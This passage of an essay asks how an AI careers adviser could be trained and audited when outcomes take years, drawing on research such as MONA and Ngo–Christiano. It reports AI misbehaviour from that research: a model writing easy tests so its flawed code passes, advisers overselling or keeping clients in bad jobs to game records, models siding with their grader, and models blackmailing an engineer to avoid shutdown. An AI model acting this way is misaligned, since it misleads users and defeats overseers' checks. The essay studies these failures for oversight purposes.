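The ratings given before the result were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest adviser. However, the purchases were imaginary, and participants learned the result right after their first rating. The study therefore shows that ratings improve when people know the result, but only in a case where somebody already knew it and could tell them.

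### What a simulated result leaves out

Liang and colleagues argue that simulated results help even when they come from the adviser's own model. That model may be wrong about the world, but its mistakes don't depend on what the adviser tells the user, so the adviser can't earn a better score by misleading people. The argument is sound with respect to deception. Using the smaller model for the simulations reduced the benefit only from 0.18 to 0.12.

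A television's list of features shows whether it has 8K resolution, but no list gives a job seeker's earnings in the ninth year. A language model that simulates careers will repeat people's shared mistakes about them. In the earlier example, 45% of people who take the weekend class end up in steady work, compared with 55% of those who take the job. Suppose counsellors and the world model both estimate the figure for the class at 74%. Suppose also that a rater who hasn't seen a result believes whatever the adviser says, and that everyone follows the advice. The table shows the chance of steady work that each kind of rating would be based on.

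| Advice | Before the result | After a simulated result | After the real result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the job, described accurately | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Take the job, oversold | 75% | 55% | 55% |
| Take the class, described as counsellors see it | 74% | 74% | 45% |
| Take the class, oversold | 90% | 74% | 45% |

Training on simulated results removes the reward for overselling, but the class still scores 19 points higher than the job. The job scores higher only when the real results are used. An adviser trained on simulated results would be honest in the sense that it would report what counsellors believe, but it would repeat their mistake of favouring the class.

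A developer can improve the world model by fitting it to past outcomes, as with a surrogate index. Because the simulation then draws on real late results, it can correct counsellors' beliefs, but it will also reproduce any confounding in the records.

The simulation has to cover enough of the future as well. Liang and colleagues prove that if a rater sees *N* steps beyond the present one, the comparison between two pieces of advice can differ from the ideal one by at most

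*γ*^(*N*+1) × (range of the reward at each step) / (1 − *γ*)

where *γ* discounts each later step. This limit shrinks exponentially as *N* grows, but not necessarily fast. If each step is a year and *γ* is 0.95, a rater who has seen two years has still not seen 90% of the possible value, and after nine years the figure is 63%. A customer with a new television learns nearly everything that matters in one step.

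Finally, the developer has to keep the conversation out of the world model's input. If the input includes the adviser's glowing description of the class, that description can affect the simulation just as it affects a human rater. Developers also shouldn't train the adviser and the world model together on the same reward, because the score would then rise whenever the simulated futures became more favourable.

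### Choosing the more realistic outcome

When outcome data are scarce, a developer might use human judgement to train the world model too. One method is to show a judge two possible outcomes and ask which is closer to what happened. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can teach the model the wrong probabilities even if the judge always answers truthfully.

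Suppose that, of the people who follow some piece of advice, half are in full-time work nine years later and half have no work. Nobody works part-time. Asked whether "part-time" or "no work" is closer to the truth, the judge picks "part-time" for everyone who works full-time, which is half of the cases. "Part-time" also beats "full-time" half the time, because it is closer to the truth for people with no work. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores, assumes that

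chance that *i* beats *j* = *pᵢ* / (*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*)

Every comparison here is evenly split, so a world model that uses its own probabilities as the *p*'s will learn to make all three equal. It will give part-time work a one-in-three chance, although that outcome never happens. More comparisons would only reinforce this error.

Shi and colleagues tested the problem in a simulation of a robot arm pushing a cube past an object it should not touch. They knew the true probability of each of 12 events because they had run every combination of the hidden conditions, such as friction. They started with a small language model whose estimates of accident risk were off by only 2.4 percentage points on average. Training on truthful comparisons moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability to events that did not occur in any run of that situation.

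The comparisons did contain the right information. In the employment example, "no work" beats "part-time" only when the person has no work, so its 50% win rate equals the share of people without work. A method that accounted for the judge's rule learned from the same comparisons and misplaced at most 1.4 percentage points. In practice, however, a developer seldom knows what rule a human judge is following.

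The distorted model turned down some safe pushes because it overestimated the risk. It lost an average of about 3 percentage points of utility per decision in the training situations, and less than 1 point when Shi and colleagues left out physically impossible events. This was one small model on one task, and a distortion in an adviser's world model might matter more or less. But the error comes from the training formula, so an office that asked counsellors which of two careers was more realistic could get the same error even if the counsellors were never wrong.

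### Judging the reasoning

Some researchers prefer to judge how a system reaches its advice, not how the advice turns out. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a non-profit research lab, made the case for this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They argue that long-range forecasting, public policy and theoretical research provide too few outcomes to train on, so AI that depends on them will fall behind in these areas. If people can check each step of the reasoning, the system can be useful before the results arrive. They also expect capable systems trained on outcomes to exploit flaws in how people measure those outcomes, possibly with disastrous effects.

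Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a related training method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it:

*rₜ* + *γrₜ*₊₁ + *γ*²*rₜ*₊₂ + …

MONA credits the action with

*rₜ* + *Aₜ*

where *Aₜ* is an overseer's judgement, given at the time, of how useful the action will be in the long run. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training it learned to write easy tests that its program could pass even when the program was wrong. With MONA the tests earned credit only for how good they looked to the overseer, and the model did not learn this trick.

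An adviser that works with people for nine years could learn a similar trick. It might urge clients to stay in bad jobs until the office had recorded them as employed. With MONA, the reward for that advice would depend on whether an overseer approved of it on its merits, not on the later record.

Judgements also tend to be much less noisy than outcomes. In the earlier calculation, the office had to follow about 570 people per arm for nine years to get an 80% chance of picking the better option. If counsellors each pick the better option 60% of the time, and make their mistakes independently, a majority of 17 counsellors will be right about 80% of the time. But if a shared belief makes each of them right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 20% of the time, and even less often if more counsellors are consulted.

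An adviser trained on approval cannot learn to prefer advice whose benefits its overseers do not foresee. Silver and Sutton object to human prejudgement for the same reason. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA may therefore perform worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, in exchange for plans people can understand.

People can often recognise a good plan they would not have thought of, so the limit is looser than it first appears. They can also learn from earlier people's outcomes. An overseer who has read the long-term results from Job Corps, for example, may approve of a course for an older trainee even though it will lower early earnings. But when no such results exist, good reasoning is only weak evidence of good advice, just as experts' approval was only weak evidence of better health in the Kenyan clinic trial.

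### Grading savings advice with an economic model

In personal finance, an economic model can do some of the overseer's work. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* describes a study by Taha Choukhmane of MIT and three co-authors. They asked 1,000 adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing, and gave these to AI models from OpenAI and Google. They then simulated people following the advice from age 22 to 89, with typical jobs, incomes, taxes and investment returns, and asked the AI models for new advice as the simulated people grew older.

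Their benchmark was a life-cycle model, which calculates how much someone should spend and save at each age. Such models usually look for the plan with the highest average value of

*u*(*c*₁) + *βu*(*c*₂) + *β*²*u*(*c*₃) + …

where *cₜ* is spending in year *t*, *u* is the satisfaction it brings, and *β* says how much the person cares about next year compared with this year. A developer could use the same calculation as a reward, and score 67 years of advice without waiting for any of them.

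By this standard the advice was fairly good. It led people to save while they worked, hold diversified share funds, and reduce their exposure to shares after 45. It was weaker at responding to change. It told people who had lost their jobs to cut spending too sharply, even when they had savings, and it let people's mix of investments drift.

"Too sharply" here means more sharply than the model recommends, and those recommendations depend on assumptions. Take someone with $100,000 to divide between two periods, no interest, and satisfaction equal to the logarithm of spending. The best amount to save is $100,000 × *β*/(1 + *β*), which is $50,000 if *β* is 1 and about $33,000 if *β* is 0.5. Saving $40,000 is therefore too little for someone with the higher *β* and too much for someone with the lower one. An economist who picks *β* for everyone is choosing how patient people ought to be. An adviser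 trained on these recommendations would also inherit any mistakes in the model about future returns or the risk of unemployment.

Following the AI's advice on requests written by women led to about $50,000 (4%) less wealth at 60 than following its advice on requests written by men. About two thirds of the gap came from how men and women wrote their requests. The rest arose because the AI changed its advice when the researchers labelled the same request as coming from a woman. According to Vereckey, Choukhmane thinks some differences may be justified because women and men have different life expectancies and income risks, but says there is no accepted benchmark for how large they should be. Until economists agree on one, grading the advice by a model can't settle whether the difference is an error.

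### Asking again later

Another approach is to keep human ratings but collect them again once people have had time to act. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that does this. Users rate a chatbot conversation straight afterwards. If an email on the same subject arrives later, such as a hotel booking after a conversation about travel, the extension shows them the conversation again and prompts them to rate it again.

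Over two weeks, eight people gave 71 pairs of ratings, with the two ratings in each pair about 44 hours apart on average. They changed their rating of trust in the answer in 40 cases, and lowered it in 32 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on a chatbot's answer, then learned that the policy no longer existed. These results are weak evidence of a general pattern, because so few people took part and 69% of the conversations were about homework. An email on the same subject also doesn't prove that anyone had acted on the advice.

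Within two days, a person can discover that a policy has been repealed, but not whether a course was worth taking. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. Specialists who rated the tool in the first week could not have reported that loss.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that AI companies offer an optional mode trained and evaluated on longer-term results, such as whether users regret a decision or make progress towards their goals. Users could choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks problems through with them, or challenges them, and could always overrule it. The developer would still have to choose how long to wait and how much weight to give to other people's interests. Anderson and colleagues want developers to make these choices openly,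 since current training already favours the present moment and the individual user by default. Making the mode optional respects users' wishes, but those who most enjoy flattery may be the least likely to switch it on.

Regret is also an imperfect measure. Someone can regret a sensible decision because of bad luck, or be content with a poor one because they never saw the alternative. An adviser that stays in touch for years could also influence the later rating, for example by assuring clients that things would have gone worse if they had ignored its advice. The protection from hindsight in the television example depends on the adviser being unable to talk to the customer again.

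An office that has randomised its advice can ask people in both groups how satisfied they are with their work and their lives, without mentioning the advice. This avoids much of the problem, because nobody has to guess what would have happened otherwise. The Cambridge–Somerville men and their matched partners could all have told McCord how their lives were going, even though the men who had counsellors could not tell her whether a counsellor had improved their lives.

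## Training on fast results and checking against slow ones

A developer can also leave nine-year outcomes out of training. The model would learn from tasks whose results arrive quickly, such as forecasting next month's news, fixing software or running a simulated business, and the developer would count on this training to improve the model's careers advice too. The developer would use the few nine-year outcomes available only to check the finished adviser. This avoids rewarding careers advice for scoring well on a poor proxy, but it works only if skill at the fast tasks carries over to careers advice.

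### Good advice or advice that people would rate highly

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, and Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued about this strategy online in 2021. Christiano had warned that AI systems pursuing easily measured goals might come to steer society. Ngo replied that developers can't do much trial and error on tasks whose results take years, so they will probably train models to reason well on short tasks and then use them on long ones. He saw little reason why such a model would chase easily measured goals on the long tasks, since it would have learned to follow instructions and could be told to "help this person find lasting work."

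Christiano answered that a model trained to follow instructions could instead learn to do whatever the person giving them would rate highly. The two lead to nearly the same behaviour on a short task, such as correcting a CV, so short tasks don't show which one the model has learned. On a nine-year question the advice can differ, because a model that follows instructions recommends the course that helps, while one that seeks high ratings recommends the course a counsellor would approve of. Ngo thought models were more likely to learn to follow instructions, since a model sees its instructions but not its ratings, and for most of training is not good at fooling people. Christiano thought models were already picking up quirks of their raters.

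Researchers can now test this directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes training a model on invented documents until it believes that its grader favors one behavior and its users want another, and then observing which it does. Changing only the model's beliefs about the grader would not be enough, because the model might assume that users want the same thing. In one training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, later versions sided more with the grader. That supports Christiano's worry, though the tests did not involve long-term advice.

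Christiano and Ngo also disagreed about whether training that works on short tasks will work on much longer ones. Christiano pointed out that if training works for tasks lasting from one second to one month, it already covers a more than two-million-fold increase in length, and going from one month to two years adds only a factor of 24. By the same reasoning, nine years is not far beyond the eight months of the longest forecasting questions described earlier, since it is less than 14 times as long. Ngo objected that a longer task is often a different task. Reducing reported crime over the next hour, for example, has little to do with reducing it over a year. Ngo allowed that prediction might be an exception. Forecasting whether someone will be in work is much the same task at any horizon, but advising them is not, because careers advice for the next week is mostly about interviews and advice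 for the next nine years is mostly about choosing a trade.

### Feedback for training and feedback for judging

Ngo distinguished feedback cheap enough to use in training from feedback that people can afford only when evaluating a finished system. Another participant suggested that the second kind could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per judgement, because developers need it only once. It can also cover much later outcomes, since people can keep monitoring a system after its release. Ngo argued that a model never trained on the expensive feedback would have little chance to learn how to game it.

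Christiano expected the gap between the two to be smaller, because developers will look for training methods that do well on the slow feedback. He also thought it quite realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans for training. With the earlier figures for job seekers, 10,000 randomised cases of one choice would be enough to detect an effect of about $1,100 a year. If the cases were split across 50 choices, with 200 each, an effect would have to be about $7,900 a year to be detected. Historical plans are also not randomised, so confounding would remain. Ten thousand plans could therefore teach a model a lot about which plans go badly wrong, but much less about which of two sensible plans is better.

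Christiano also doubted that expensive feedback could reveal which kind of adviser the developer has, because an adviser that seeks approval would look good over long periods too. This objection is strong when the feedback is a human judgement. Employment records depend less on approval, so they can expose an adviser that recommends what counsellors like, if what counsellors like differs from what works.

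### Forecasts over five, ten and 25 years

Hardly anyone has scored forecasts over the periods that matter here. The best evidence comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997 they asked specialists and other well-informed people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders. The table gives the Brier scores (lower is better). The base-rate forecast gives every country the same probability, equal to how often the event actually happened, which nobody could have known at the time.

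| Subject | Horizon | How often it happened | Base-rate forecast | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

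Scores got worse the further ahead the forecasts were, 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. This is partly because the events become more common over longer periods, which makes them harder to score well on. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares forecasts with the base rate within each group of questions. For specialists on nuclear weapons, error was about two thirds lower than the base-rate forecast's at ten years and half lower at 25. On borders, it was about a third lower at ten years and an eighth lower at 25. These fractions are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

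Specialist knowledge of nuclear weapons improved forecasts up to 25 years ahead, while specialists on borders did no better than anyone else over any period. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a companion article, reports that the nuclear specialists' lead over the others grew as forecasts looked further ahead. So a developer who measures how quickly accuracy fades in one subject can't assume the same rate in another.

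Tetlock and colleagues call their study small and exploratory. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, they spent about a minute on each country, and the correct answer to the nuclear questions was "yes" only for India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects, such as borders, to give forecasters a fair chance, and a person's career can change much faster than those.

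### Language models at different horizons

Language models have been tested over much shorter horizons. *ForecastBench* (2024) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The model's Brier score, a measure of error, was 0.163 at 30 days and 0.110 at 180 days, while the superforecasters scored 0.121 and 0.082. The model's error was about a third higher than theirs at those two horizons, but lower at 90 days. Both did better at 180 days than at 30, which suggests that the 180-day questions happened to be easier.

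Models have since improved a great deal. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, though its superforecaster data date from 2024. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no human or AI forecaster had reliably beaten the market price supplied with questions from prediction markets.

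Comparisons with a market can make models look better at long range than they are. In *TimeSeek* (2026), four of ten models beat the market price a day after a market opened, and the best had 17% less error than the price. A day before the market closed, every model had at least 70% more error than the price. The early price was probably easier to beat because few people had traded yet. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) also found some models ahead of the market at longer horizons, but the models were generally less accurate the earlier they made their forecasts.

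Short-term accuracy may not help in choosing between long-term forecasters either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks to humanity. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well, so three years of results gave no reason to prefer either group's longer-term forecasts.

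### Does training carry over?

*Curating the Future*, a conference version of Chandak and colleagues' work on forecasting, reports that training a model to forecast the news also improved its calibration on unrelated benchmarks, meaning that its stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely. This is encouraging because an adviser's stated confidence should reflect how likely it is to be right. But the answers to those benchmark questions already exist, so the result shows that calibration can transfer between subjects, not that it transfers from short horizons to long ones.

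Anthropic's research on training its model Claude to behave well gives mixed evidence on whether training in one kind of situation carries over to others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the AI's values reduced it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this text reduced it to about 1%. The researchers got the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text when they trained the model to advise users facing ethical dilemmas. That training also produced the best results on a broader set of automated tests, where training on cases like the original test brought no improvement.

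In December, Lindsey (2026) was less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found some training that generalized well and some that did not. Other work from Anthropic's fellowship programme also suggests that the results depend on the details of the training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report fixes that carried over to new tests and to larger models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that two models given identical alignment training can adopt different values, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand. Two advisers could likewise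 have the same record on fast tasks and give different advice on slow ones.

None of these alignment studies concerns long horizons. Even the training on advice rewarded answers that fitted Anthropic's principles, and nobody followed up with users to see what the advice led to. The simulated wholesaler comes closer, because the model practised only on the end of a quarter and then ran an unfamiliar business for a full quarter, but its gain in profit could have been due to chance. The evidence beyond a few months comes from Tetlock and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, and it is about people making forecasts, not AI giving advice. An office that relies on transfer to long horizons is therefore making an untested assumption and needs to run its own check.

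### What to record and what to hold back

The office has to record each recommendation in a form that it can score years later. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, examined old long-range forecasts and found many too imprecise to assess. In one from 1980, the predicted world population for 2000 was 6.35 billion. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, but the forecast included no range or probability, so nobody can say whether it was right. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if an agency stops collecting the statistic.

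"You would probably benefit from retraining" has the same fault. The office should instead store a statement such as "70% chance of steady work in March 2036 if this person takes the course", and define steady work as earnings in each of the previous four quarters of the tax records. It should also store a similar forecast for taking the job, and forecasts for earlier dates. With these it should keep the date, the model version, the person's file as it stood that day, and the probability with which the office assigned each option.

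On the first day, the office should also choose by lottery whose outcomes it will keep out of training, including the training of any surrogate index. Holding back 6,000 of 18,000 outcomes raises the standard errors of estimates made from the rest by only about 22%. Developers must not repeatedly use the held-out outcomes to pick the best version of the adviser, because the winner may only have been lucky. Kutasov and colleagues' results also suggest that training on cases resembling the audit may improve the audit score without improving the advice.

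Finally, the office should record what a counsellor would have recommended to each person. When the adviser and the counsellor agree, a good outcome doesn't reveal whether the adviser chose the option most likely to work or the one most likely to be approved. Only the cases where they disagree can help distinguish the two, and there may be few of those. If they disagree about 600 of 6,000 people, and half of those are randomly assigned to each option, the audit can reliably detect only a difference of about 11 percentage points or more.

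### An audit of four advising rules

Suppose that in 2027 the office sets aside 6,000 job seekers, 2,000 of each of three kinds. It tosses a coin to assign each person to the course or the job. We assume that everyone complies. The table shows the share in steady work and the effect of the course in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the late effect.

| Kind of job seeker | 18 months: job, course | Nine years: job, course | Early effect | Late effect |
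|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a shrinking trade | 70%, 55% | 50%, 62% | −15 | +12 (8 to 16) |
| From a growing trade | 80%, 60% | 72%, 66% | −20 | −6 (−10 to −2) |
| New to work | 45%, 50% | 48%, 47% | +5 | −1 (−5 to 3) |

The effect clearly reverses for people from shrinking trades. For newcomers the sign also changes, but the late effect is too close to zero to call a reversal. The office should report the two cases differently, because the early effect has the wrong sign for people from shrinking trades, while for newcomers it is a benefit that is no longer detectable later.

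Because a coin toss decided who took the course, the office can use the same people to score any advising rule. It compares two simple rules with two AI advisers. One adviser learned from employment at 18 months and recommends the course only to newcomers. The other learned from fast tasks in other fields and recommends the course to newcomers and people from shrinking trades.

| Advising rule | In steady work at 18 months | In steady work after nine years |
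|---|---|---|
| Adviser trained on 18-month employment | 66.7% | 56.3% |
| Job for everyone | 65.0% | 56.7% |
| Adviser trained on fast tasks elsewhere | 61.7% | 60.3% |
| Course for everyone | 55.0% | 58.3% |

The rule that ranks first at 18 months ranks last after nine years, though its late result is indistinguishable from that of sending everyone to the job. The adviser trained on fast tasks beats "job for everyone" by 3.7 points after nine years, with an interval from 1.6 to 5.7, so its skill carried over in this invented case. ForecastBench provides a real comparison of early and late rankings, publishing a preliminary ranking after about ten days and a main one after 50. The Forecasting Research Institute says the early rankings are fairly stable, but 50 days is a short time for a ranking to change.

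### Checking the forecasts at each horizon

An adviser can rank the options well and still give people false expectations. To check this, the office scores the second adviser's forecasts for the 3,000 people who happened to receive the option it recommended. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) explains how to split the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

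Calibration error is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often the outcome occurred among the people who received that forecast. Uncertainty equals *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the overall frequency of the outcome. This is also the score of the base-rate forecast. Resolution is higher when the adviser separates people with good prospects from people with poor ones.

| Horizon | Average forecast | In steady work | Calibration error | Uncertainty | Resolution | Brier score |
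|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 61.7% | 61.7% | 0.000 | 0.236 | 0.017 | 0.219 |
| 3 years | 64.3% | 61.7% | 0.001 | 0.236 | 0.011 | 0.226 |
| 9 years | 70.0% | 60.3% | 0.010 | 0.239 | 0.011 | 0.239 |

At 18 months the adviser's error is 7% lower than the base-rate forecast's. After nine years it is barely lower, because overoptimism has cancelled out the benefit of telling people apart. Lowering every nine-year forecast by 10 points would have made the error about 4% lower than the base-rate forecast's. The office could have anticipated the problem in 2030, since the three-year forecasts were already too high by about three times the standard error.

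The adviser's recommendations would still be sound if it were equally optimistic about both options. But suppose it told newcomers they had a 60% chance of steady work if they took the course and 52% if they took the job, when the real figures were 47% and 48%. It would have predicted an 8-point benefit from the course that did not appear in the audit.

The developers will have replaced this adviser long before 2036, so the audit is mainly evidence about the training method. If the latest model was trained on fast tasks in much the same way, the office has some reason to expect similar strengths and the same optimism. The office can also have the latest model make recommendations from the 2027 files, but its training data may include what happened to the labour market after 2027.

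### When the adviser should decline

Before it opens the results, the office should decide when the adviser must not recommend anything. Otherwise it will be tempted to excuse a failure or choose a threshold that its adviser passes. It might allow a recommendation only if the 95% interval for the late effect excludes zero. Under that rule, the adviser in this audit could recommend the course to people from shrinking trades and the job to people from growing ones. It would tell newcomers that the records don't show which is better, describe what each option involves, and leave the choice to them.

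A strict threshold also has drawbacks. With 1,000 people per arm, an adviser bound by this rule would decline more than half the time even if the course truly raised the chance of steady work by 4 points. People still have to choose, and when two options cost about the same, weak evidence may be better than none. The office could let the adviser mention a weaker result as long as it states the interval, and reserve the strict rule for advice that is expensive to follow or hard to reverse, such as giving up a secure job.

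The office also needs a rule for cases that the audit doesn't cover, such as a new course or a kind of job seeker missing from the reserve. It could limit the adviser's forecasts to as far ahead as it has checked them, which would be three years in 2030. If applied strictly, this limit would prevent the adviser from making any nine-year recommendation until 2036.

To get an answer sooner, the office could audit the adviser on an old randomised trial such as GAIN or Job Corps. The model has probably read the published conclusions of both, so a good result might reflect memory more than judgement. A long-running trial whose late results are still unpublished would be a better test.
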